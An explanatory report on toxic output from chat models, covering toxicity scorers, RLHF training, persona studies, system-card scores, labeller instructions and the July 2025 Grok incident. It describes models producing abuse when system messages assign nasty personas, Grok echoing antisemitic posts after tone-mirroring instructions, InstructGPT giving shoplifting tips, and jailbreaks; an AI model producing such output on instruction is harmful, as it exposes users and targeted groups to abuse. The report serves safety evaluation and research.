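# Toxic output from ChatGPT-style models and the part played by human harm labels

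## What toxicity means and how a chat model learns from human ratings

ChatGPT and its competitors are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. They then pay people, called labellers, to write, rate or rank answers, and use these judgements to adjust the model. The adjustment turns a program that continues web pages into one that answers questions, usually politely.

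Chat models sometimes insult, demean and threaten people, although they are trained to produce answers that human labellers rate highly. Most people dislike abuse, and labellers' instructions treat it as a fault. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with labellers who had to consider biased or toxic language when they judged an answer. The labels may fail to convey the labellers' dislike of abuse to the model, or something else may outweigh the labels. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of toxic text and a fairly exact idea of what a model learns from a label.

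### Toxicity and its neighbours

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, an online service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. A mild example is "That is a stupid question and you should be embarrassed to have asked it."

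Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical history of the service, that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment both to be rude and to drive people away, while its labelling instructions accepted either one. A rude comment that would have driven nobody away could therefore count as toxic in the data used to train the scorer.

Other kinds of unwelcome text overlap with toxicity. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. "People of that faith have no place in this town" is hateful even when said calmly. Stereotyping attributes a trait to a whole group, as in "Old people can't learn to use computers", and the trait can be complimentary. Dangerous instructions are harmful because of what a reader can do with them, so a polite explanation of how to break into a neighbour's car may contain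 no insult. Profanity is the use of swear words, which can be free of abuse, as in "That was a damn good concert".

Perspective scores some of these separately, including profanity, threats and identity attacks. aiXamine's *Perspective API*, a guide to a set of model tests, describes identity attacks as negative or hateful comments about someone's identity. Many researchers nevertheless use only the general toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues criticise studies that use that score to answer questions about hate speech or AI safety without mentioning the mismatch. The labels in chat training can be even broader. InstructGPT's labellers recorded separately whether an answer denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice, or contained sexual or violent content. A model could improve on one of these counts and still be just as rude.

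### What a score of 0.6 means

Perspective takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1, using a model trained on comments labelled for toxicity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 38 million training records. Jigsaw took these records from real traffic to the service, translated them into several languages and gave them to human labellers.

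Jigsaw presents the Perspective score as a probability. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, gives the example of "You are an idiot", which may score 0.8, meaning that eight people in ten would perceive it as toxic. On that reading, a score of 0.6 means that six readers in ten would call the text toxic. The score doesn't measure how nasty the text is. In an example from Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the guide to a similar service, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", which describes worse violence. Similarly, a blunt childish insult can score higher than a serious threat in quiet language.

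Researchers disagree about whether the scores can even be read as probabilities. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) accept this reading in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, that is, adjusted its raw outputs to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on texts that were half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix unlike that of any real forum.

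If a score is perfectly calibrated on a collection split evenly between toxic and non-toxic texts, the odds that a text scoring 0.6 is toxic are 6 to 4. On a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a comment with the same score fall to 6 to 36, or a chance of about 14 per cent. The objection is serious for anybody estimating how much toxic text a model produces. It matters less when comparing two models on the same prompts, provided the same version of Perspective scored both.

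That condition is hard to meet. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without a public log of changes and gave users no way to stay on an old version. Gehman and colleagues used a network trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, while the model Lees and colleagues describe has a different design and was trained on different data. Perspective has two other limits that matter especially for chat models. It scores a text without its context, so friendly teasing and a stranger's insult get the same score if the words match. It also scores only the first 501 characters, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and a chat model's answer can easily run past that before it turns abusive.

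### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the older research on toxic output pairs Perspective with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings published by Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from a large set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt, which averages about a dozen tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or higher by themselves and count as toxic.

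To test a model, a researcher gives it a set of prompts, collects 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and scores them all with Perspective. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all the prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher.

Both figures describe a model near its worst. If a model has a 3 per cent chance of producing a toxic continuation on each try, its chance of producing at least one in 25 tries is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53 per cent. A model can therefore have a toxicity probability of one half even though nearly all its continuations are clean. The test also involves finishing somebody else's sentence, which suits a raw language model better than an assistant replying to a person.

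### The end of Perspective API

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with migration.

No single tool dominates. Google Cloud's moderation service has a "Toxic" category with nearly the same wording. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Detoxify, an open-source scorer, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models, check text against a written policy that the user supplies, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

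Other researchers use a general-purpose language model as a judge. *TriEval* (2026) does this to avoid relying on an outside service that can change between versions. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse in the communities around a genre of romance games, uses Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several general language models side by side.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version researchers can cite and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so some old results can still be checked. New model outputs will need another scorer, and scores from a judge model are not interchangeable with Perspective's.

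### From web text to chat model

Training starts with pretraining on web text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the actual next token more probable. This objective treats polite and rude text the same way, so when a forum argument turns nasty, the model is trained to predict the nasty text.

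Some developers clean the text before training. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have scored pretraining text with Perspective and removed what it flagged. Such a filter leaves in any toxic text the scorer misses, and researchers who later test the finished model with the same scorer will miss the same kinds of toxicity.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate these answers, again by predicting tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts.

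Writing example answers is slow, and Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers therefore go on to collect comparisons, in which the model produces several answers to one prompt and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking is then split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers and a label showing which one the labeller preferred. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

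A preference pair records very little about a labeller's judgement. Some developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that training usually uses only which answer they chose. That answer may still be poor, because the labeller only judged it better than the alternatives shown.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the labellers' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. For each preference pair, training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small:

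loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The bracket holds the gap between the two scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts this gap into a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that the labeller would choose the answer they chose. The minus logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. If the two answers score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

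The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of contests. In this model, every item has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Lambert shows that the predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural point below which an answer is unacceptable. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero, so they shifted the scores to make the labellers' own written answers average 0.

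Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. The language model, starting from its SFT version, answers a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case, and no labeller looks at the results. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Across all prompts and answers, the aim is to maximise the average of:

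r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the SFT model it started from. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, and β sets its size. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses about 0.3 points of reward.

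Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model trained too hard to raise its scores produces text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty also has a drawback for toxicity, since it keeps the finished model close to an earlier one that learned most of its language from the web. The main version of InstructGPT was trained with an additional term that kept it learning from pretraining text throughout RLHF.

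Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Lambert describes it as a way to solve the same RLHF objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Where toxic text can get through

Human judgement can first let toxic text through in the labelling instructions, which set what labellers mark down and which goal takes priority when a user asks for something abusive. It can also do so when labellers compare answers, because one answer in a pair is ranked higher even if both are insulting. Much also depends on whom the developer hires, since people disagree about what counts as an insult and the reward model learns from the judgements of those labellers. The model also picks up abusive language in pretraining,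 and fine-tuning may make that language less likely without erasing it. Finally, the rules in force when somebody uses the model matter, because a business or a user can ask a finished chat model to play a rude character.

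## When trained chat models produce toxic text, and how often

Chat models seldom produce abusive text at their default settings, but the same model can do so repeatedly when told to play an unpleasant person or given a hateful thread to reply to. A toxicity rate therefore applies to the conditions under which it was measured, and those conditions differ widely among published rates.

### Playing a character

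For *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) collected more than 500,000 outputs from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) in March 2023 and scored their toxicity with Perspective. They used OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build products on the model. Anyone using the API can write a system message, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. They used this message to tell the model to talk like a particular person, in that person's style and vocabulary.

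The researchers tried 90 of these characters, or personas. Sixty-nine were historical figures, including dictators, journalists, athletes and politicians. Twelve were ordinary names paired with a country, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person". The model did two tasks as each persona. In the first, it commented on more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, races, genders and professions, and the researchers collected five responses to each request. In the second, it continued 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once each. The openings were drawn equally from ten bands of toxicity, so about half of them already scored above 0.5.

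| Persona | Requests for abuse answered | Toxicity of comments | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 92% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 94% | 0.64 | 0.49 |

With no persona, the model refused most requests for abusive comments, and those it did write were mild. When told to act as "a bad person", it almost never refused, and its toxicity score was more than five times as high. As "a good person", it scored slightly below the default. Even the persona "a normal person" nearly tripled the share of requests that the model answered.

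The historical figures fell between these extremes. Dictators averaged 0.40, journalists 0.29, athletes 0.24, politicians from democracies 0.18 and businesspeople 0.15. Individual politicians varied about as much as whole professions did. The Nelson Mandela persona scored 0.13 and the Richard Nixon persona 0.35. Deshpande and colleagues also asked how likely each person was to be "bad", using an older OpenAI model because ChatGPT often declined to answer. The personas of people the older model rated more likely to be bad tended to be more toxic, with a correlation of 0.7.

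### Who the abuse was aimed at

Toxicity also varied with the target. Averaged over all personas, comments about sexual orientations scored 0.33 and comments about genders 0.31, against 0.27 for countries and 0.22 for races. Scores varied widely within these categories too. Comments about Africans averaged 0.10 and comments about Northern Europeans 0.29. Comments about men and non-binary people were more toxic than those about women, and comments about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than those about heterosexual people.

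Some of these results reverse the pattern of abuse online, where men and Northern Europeans are less common targets. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that RLHF caused the reversal, because the human feedback may have covered some groups better than others. If labellers had marked down insults against Africans more consistently than insults against Northern Europeans, a reward model would have learned that difference and passed it on to the chat model.

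The idea is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it because they had neither the labels nor a pre-RLHF version of the model to compare. Perspective might also give higher toxicity scores to some group names than to others. Testing this would require sentences that are identical except for the group. The reversal also doesn't hold in every case, since the model's output was less toxic about heterosexual people than about bisexual people.

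When the model imitated dictators, it was harsher about countries in Europe and the Americas than about countries in Africa and Asia, and harshest about countries associated with colonial powers. Many of the dictators attacked those powers in their own speeches, so the model may simply have been imitating them accurately.

### How far to trust the persona figures

These scores overstate how abusive ChatGPT was in normal use, because most of the requests asked for something bad about the subject. When Deshpande and colleagues compared wordings, answers averaged 0.17 for a neutral request for a comment, 0.28 for a request for something bad and 0.32 for a request for something toxic. The model answered every neutral request but only 55 per cent of those that asked for something toxic.

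The results for neutral requests are more worrying for anyone building a product, because more than 8 per cent of the responses scored above 0.5 for toxicity even though the user had asked for nothing unpleasant. A company that gave its chatbot a colourful character could have exposed its customers to abuse.

The comment scores also use the highest of five samples, which raises every persona's score, but by different amounts. At the refusal rates in the table, five requests to the default model would produce fewer than one real answer on average, while five requests to "a bad person" would produce nearly five. The highest of five answers tends to score higher than a single answer even when all come from the same distribution, so some of the jump from 0.11 to 0.62 reflects fewer refusals rather than harsher language.

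The continuation task doesn't have this problem, because the model continued each opening only once. The average on that task still rose from 0.09 to 0.42 for "a bad person" and 0.53 for "a nasty person". There is little doubt that the persona has an effect, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

The results also depend on how the scorer, Perspective, ranks different kinds of unpleasantness, as two examples in the paper show. In the voice of the journalist Hunter S. Thompson, the model produced a sweary, comically exaggerated complaint about children that scored 0.92. As "a hateful person", it produced an attack on a country for its immigrants and its laws on gay rights that scored 0.81. Most readers would probably find the second more harmful, but swearing is easier to recognise as toxic.

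OpenAI has replaced gpt-3.5-turbo many times, so none of these numbers applies to a current model. They are still evidence of how much a single instruction could change the output of a model already trained with RLHF.

### Continuing a toxic sentence

The best-known figures from the same period come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48 per cent of the time and GPT-4 0.73 per cent. These figures measure how often a model finishes a piece of web text in a toxic way, though people often quote them as the toxicity of ChatGPT overall.

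The sentence giving the figures omits the scorer, the threshold for "toxic" and the number of continuations per prompt. If the figures are rates per continuation, they look far lower than Gehman and colleagues' "toxicity probability", which is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries at a prompt. A rate of 0.73 per cent spread evenly over all prompts would give a toxicity probability of about 17 per cent, and 6.48 per cent would give about 81 per cent. Both probabilities would be lower if the toxic continuations came mostly from a few prompts, as they probably do.

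The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify. GPT-4 was more capable to begin with. OpenAI had also added safety prompts to its RLHF training, used GPT-4 itself to grade answers against written rules, and collected extra example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The ninefold drop reflects all of these changes together, so it doesn't measure the effect of human harm labels alone.

OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that models could still behave badly after RLHF, on both safe and unsafe requests, and gave vague instructions to labellers as one possible reason. Users could also still find jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

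### OpenAI's tests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now reports this kind of result in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, and has largely stopped using sentence-completion tests. Its older tests of disallowed content became so easy that they no longer separated one model from the next, so it built a harder set from real conversations in which its models had given poor answers. The GPT-5 system card describes these conversations as multilingual, with many exchanges between user and model. A language model judges whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share of answers that comply.

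OpenAI's late-2025 system card for GPT-5.2 reports the share of each model's answers that complied with policy. GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.770 for harassment and 0.802 for hate, so almost a quarter of its answers to the harassment prompts broke the policy. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, had done better on both, with scores of 0.836 and 0.897. The "thinking" version improved on harassment, from 0.749 in GPT-5.1 to 0.859 in GPT-5.2.

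In May 2026 OpenAI merged its harassment and hate tests because they overlapped. The scores since then look much better:

| Model | Hate score, including harassment |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.982 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 0.965 |

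These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that August's update to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and test sets change. The merger is one such change, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 0.80 to a perfect score within a few months comes from the models and how much from the test.

The small differences between scores in the table mean little. Scores of 0.982 and 0.965 are what one and two failures in 57 conversations would give, though a larger set could produce the same fractions. If the set is that small, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of around 5 per cent on such prompts. OpenAI finds no statistically significant difference on hate between either GPT-5.6 model and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

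GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all the safety evaluations. Its score for hate in prompts that combine text and images fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI also found it less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach judgemental warnings to its answers, so its safety results are unlikely to come from simply refusing anything that looks sensitive.

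These scores overstate toxicity in everyday use in some ways and understate it in others. OpenAI picked conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also switches off the filters and other safeguards used in the real product. Both choices make the models look worse than they would to an ordinary user. But the tests count only breaches of OpenAI's policy, so a sneering answer passes if the policy allows it.

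### What people and AI judges count as harmful

OpenAI relies on language models to do the grading. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared such graders with human ones in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* They gave three small open models (Mistral 7B-Instruct, MPT 7B-Instruct and a version of StableLM) prompts from HH, a public dataset of conversations and human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. Seventeen pairs of students rated the answers to 984 prompts.

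Atil and colleagues found harm in 58 per cent of Mistral's answers, 61 per cent of MPT's and 49 per cent of StableLM's. Those rates are far higher than GPT-4's 0.73 per cent, but the two tests have little in common. Atil and colleagues chose prompts likely to trigger harm, and they counted leaked personal information and encouragement of crime as well as offensive language, so a politely worded guide to robbery would count. The three models are also small and old. Still, the figures show that a model tuned to follow instructions can give harmful answers to simple one-off prompts, without an elaborate jailbreak.

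Atil and colleagues then had three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, judge the same answers. All three found less harm than the students did. The closest match was on MPT, where Sonnet flagged 56 per cent of answers and the students 61 per cent. If newer judge models also find less harm than people do, automatic tests will make chat models look safer than people would find them.

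The AI judges also ranked the answers differently from the students. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the students and the AI judges ran from about 0.5 to 0.6, while the AI judges agreed with one another at about 0.7 to 0.8. Atil and colleagues conclude that AI ratings are not on a par with human ones, which seems a little strong for the best judge, Sonnet. On a subset of 85 prompts that the researchers rated themselves, Sonnet's agreement with the students was 0.67 and the researchers' agreement with the students was 0.66. Some of the gap between people and AI judges is the ordinary disagreement about harm that also occurs between people.

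### Grok in July 2025

Researchers in the persona study wrote instructions that made a model abusive. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI did this by accident with its chatbot Grok, which replies to people on the social network X when they mention it in a thread. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler.

xAI apologised a few days later and published an explanation. An update to the software that feeds Grok on X had brought outdated code back into use, and it stayed active for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions that the model had been receiving and blamed three of them. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to pick up the tone and context of the post it was answering and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these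 lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo hate speech already in the thread.

The instruction about tone is the most revealing because it in effect had Grok take on whatever persona the thread supplied. In a friendly thread it would have produced friendly replies, so a short test with polite users might have found nothing wrong. In an extremist thread, following it meant writing extremist ones.

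xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is fair in one sense, since nobody had retrained Grok and changing the instructions put an end to the episode. It is still only half an explanation. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The model had to be able to write such posts already, and its safety training had to be weak enough for a few lines about tone to outweigh it. The explanation is also xAI's own, and the company did not publish the experiments behind it.

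### Users who are abusive themselves

How often users are rude matters if a hostile conversation can make a model hostile. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a study by the company Searchable of messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. About a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. The study covered 8 million messages, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that in a separate survey by the customer-service company Tidio, most people admitted swearing at a chatbot at least once, and many were rude and polite in the same conversation.

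These figures are shares of people, not messages, so somebody who swore once in a year counts the same as somebody who does it daily. We can't use them to work out what fraction of conversations turn hostile, but they show that abuse from users is common enough for any popular chatbot to receive it constantly.

Most of the hostility from users is a reaction to bad service. 葉 reports that 52 per cent of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Another 8 per cent came after the chatbot had refused a request or lectured the user. Over-refusal therefore creates some of the hostility that a model then has to handle calmly, an effect that safety scores miss. Abusive users got their problem solved 24 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for other users. This needn't mean that insults make the answers worse, since people are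 more likely to swear when a conversation is already going badly.

It is harder to tell whether models return users' insults. OpenAI's hate and harassment test includes long conversations but gives one score for all of them, so it can't show whether a model is more likely to be hostile to someone who has just insulted it. OpenAI also uses simulated users who respond to the model and keep pressing it over a long exchange. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results from these simulations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, none of which is about trading insults. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of acceptable answers ranged from 0.901 on self-harm to 0.981 on mental health.

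The press sometimes reports single cases. *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих*, a Russian magazine article by Копылова about why people demean chatbots, mentions that Google's Gemini once insulted a user and wished him dead. Копылова argues that this made the news while users' curses at chatbots do not, because those happen every day. That is reasonable evidence that users insult chatbots more often than chatbots insult users, but press coverage can't show how often models produce toxic text. Nobody reports the conversations in which a model stayed polite, and a user who provoked an insult on purpose may not mention it.

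AI companies have also begun to treat users' abuse of chat models as a problem. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited sustained and needless abuse or cruelty towards its Claude models.

### Languages other than English

OpenAI's harder test set improves on RealToxicityPrompts, whose openings are in English, by including several languages. But the published hate score pools them. Suppose a model fails 30 per cent of the time in one language, which accounts for a tenth of the conversations, and never fails in the others. Its pooled score would be 0.97, about the same as the scores for recent models, even though it would work much worse for speakers of that language. Only a separate score for each language could rule this out.

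### What a low average hides

The same arithmetic applies to every condition that makes toxic text more likely. In a hypothetical service, one conversation in a thousand involves a nasty persona, and the model is abusive in 60 per cent of those conversations and in one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is low, at about 0.06 per cent, or six conversations in 10,000, but more than 98 per cent of the abuse occurs in conversations with the persona.

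People who want toxic output can also keep trying, and a small chance of failure on each try adds up. Deshpande and colleagues saw ChatGPT refuse a request on one try and answer it abusively on another. Failures also add up when people seek dangerous assistance rather than insults. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for such assistance, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attacks.

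A developer also learns little from an average about what to fix. On the invented service, halving the abuse in persona conversations would cut the overall rate almost in half, while halving it in ordinary conversations would lower the rate by less than one per cent of its value.

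## What labellers were told to count as harmful

If a user asks a chat model to write something abusive, an abusive answer is helpful in one sense and harmful in another. Labellers who rank answers to such a request use the developer's instructions to decide whether helpfulness or harm matters more. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are the best documented.

### Choosing the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text in prompts and answers that the researchers had already flagged. "Sensitive" meant anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text as well as toxic, sexual and violent text. Candidates also ranked answers to the same prompt, wrote replies to delicate requests, and named the topics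 and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question because it wanted a team that could cover many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

The cutoffs were 75 per cent agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice of labellers subjectively. A test like this favours people who agree with OpenAI's researchers about what is harmful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model partly on their own preferences, since they also wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room.

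Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a degree. People from other backgrounds might have judged harm differently.

The screened labellers agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used it only for evaluation. That group agreed on 77 per cent, so the screening did not produce an unusually consistent team. These figures cover every kind of prompt, so agreement on harm alone could be higher or lower. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so the training data records few of these disagreements.

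### OpenAI's definition of harmless

According to the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues reprint, a harmless answer should cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people. It should also do no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. OpenAI added some examples of harmless behaviour:

- being kind and considerate to people, without belittling particular groups
- avoiding insults, threats, crude language and any encouragement of violence
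- leaving out sex and violence "if it's not asked for"
- steering clear of bad practical advice and of anything that encourages crime

The instructions make an exception for sexual or violent content that the user requested, such as a gory horror story, but not for abusive language. On a literal reading, an insulting answer counts as harmful even when the user asked for insults. Many requests fall under both rules, such as a murder scene in which the killer taunts the victim, and labellers had to use their own judgement.

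OpenAI told labellers to prefer a more truthful and harmless answer to a more helpful one in most cases. They could reverse this if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task wasn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

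That question works well for insults aimed at the user, because users don't want a customer assistant to call them stupid. It is less useful when a user asks for insults about someone else, since that user may be pleased with the result.

### Opposite priorities in training and testing

OpenAI used these instructions for the final evaluation. When labellers produced the training data, it told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness.

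Suppose a user asks for a cruel poem about a colleague. One answer provides the poem, and the other politely declines and offers a gentle joke. A labeller who puts helpfulness first ranks the poem higher, which trains the reward model to score it above the refusal. A labeller in the final evaluation would probably rank the refusal higher, but by then the model has already learned from the first ranking.

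Ouyang and colleagues put harmlessness and truthfulness first in evaluation, "since this is what we really care about", but not in training, because that would have meant deciding what the model should refuse. They thought developers should be able to adjust what a model refuses for each product, since a refusal that suits a children's tutor may be wrong for a crime writer. They also worried that a model trained to refuse harmful requests might start refusing innocent ones that look similar.

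### Why OpenAI dropped "potentially harmful"

Earlier in the project, labellers marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this label because labellers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. A toxic paragraph that can hurt people when a public chatbot produces it can be useful for training a toxicity detector. Many of the prompts also came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out models, so labellers often had no finished product to consider.

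OpenAI replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions. Labellers recorded whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, and whether it encouraged or failed to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. They also answered the questions mentioned earlier about protected classes, harmful advice, and sexual or violent content. A labeller can answer most of these by reading the text, without guessing where it will be used.

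This made the labels clearer but left no specific label for ordinary rudeness. An answer that calls the user an idiot doesn't denigrate a protected class or contain violence. Labellers could flag it only under the question about customer assistants, which also covers many other faults.

The reward model learned only from the rankings, so the yes-or-no answers played no direct part in training. OpenAI used them to describe the finished models. On customers' ordinary prompts, labellers found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant than those of GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from. The specific harms were too rare to show any significant difference between the two models.

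### How toxic InstructGPT turned out to be

Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts for a harder test. Their labellers judged how the largest versions of GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT continued 1,729 sentence openings. Sometimes the prompt also included an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased.

Labellers had separate instructions for this task. These used Perspective's definition of toxicity without the part about driving people out of a conversation. Labellers rated each continuation from 0 (not toxic) to 2 (unambiguously toxic) and recorded whether it was more or less toxic than they expected from the opening.

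When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction it had no advantage. Both the labellers' ratings and Perspective's scores showed this pattern.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran a larger automatic test on 5,000 openings, which added an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives average Perspective scores for the largest models:

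| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| After RLHF, without extra web text | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with extra web text) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

The researchers drew prompts evenly from across the toxicity scale, which makes every score higher than it would be on a typical sample. The comparisons between models are therefore more useful than the scores themselves.

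GPT-3 hardly responded to the instructions. Its toxicity score rose by 0.052 between the respectful and the offensive condition, while InstructGPT's rose by 0.204. In the offensive condition, InstructGPT reliably wrote very toxic text even when the opening was mild. Training had made the model much better at following instructions, whether they asked for respectful or offensive text.

In the respectful condition, nearly all the improvement appeared after SFT, which trained the model only to imitate labellers' example answers. The score was 0.199 after SFT and 0.196 for InstructGPT, so the preference pairs seem to have added very little. In the offensive condition, toxicity fell slightly after SFT and rose sharply only after RLHF.

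The SFT model's low toxicity scores may make it look better than it is. Labellers found its continuations the least toxic but also the least plausible, and they liked them least overall. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text, which leaves little opportunity for toxic content.

### How much the helpfulness rule explains

There are good reasons to think that the decision to put helpfulness first made the models more toxic on request. It would teach a reward model to give high scores to abuse that users asked for, and toxicity on request rose sharply at the stage where the reward model was introduced. In a related failure, InstructGPT gave practical tips when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to prioritising helpfulness in the training data.

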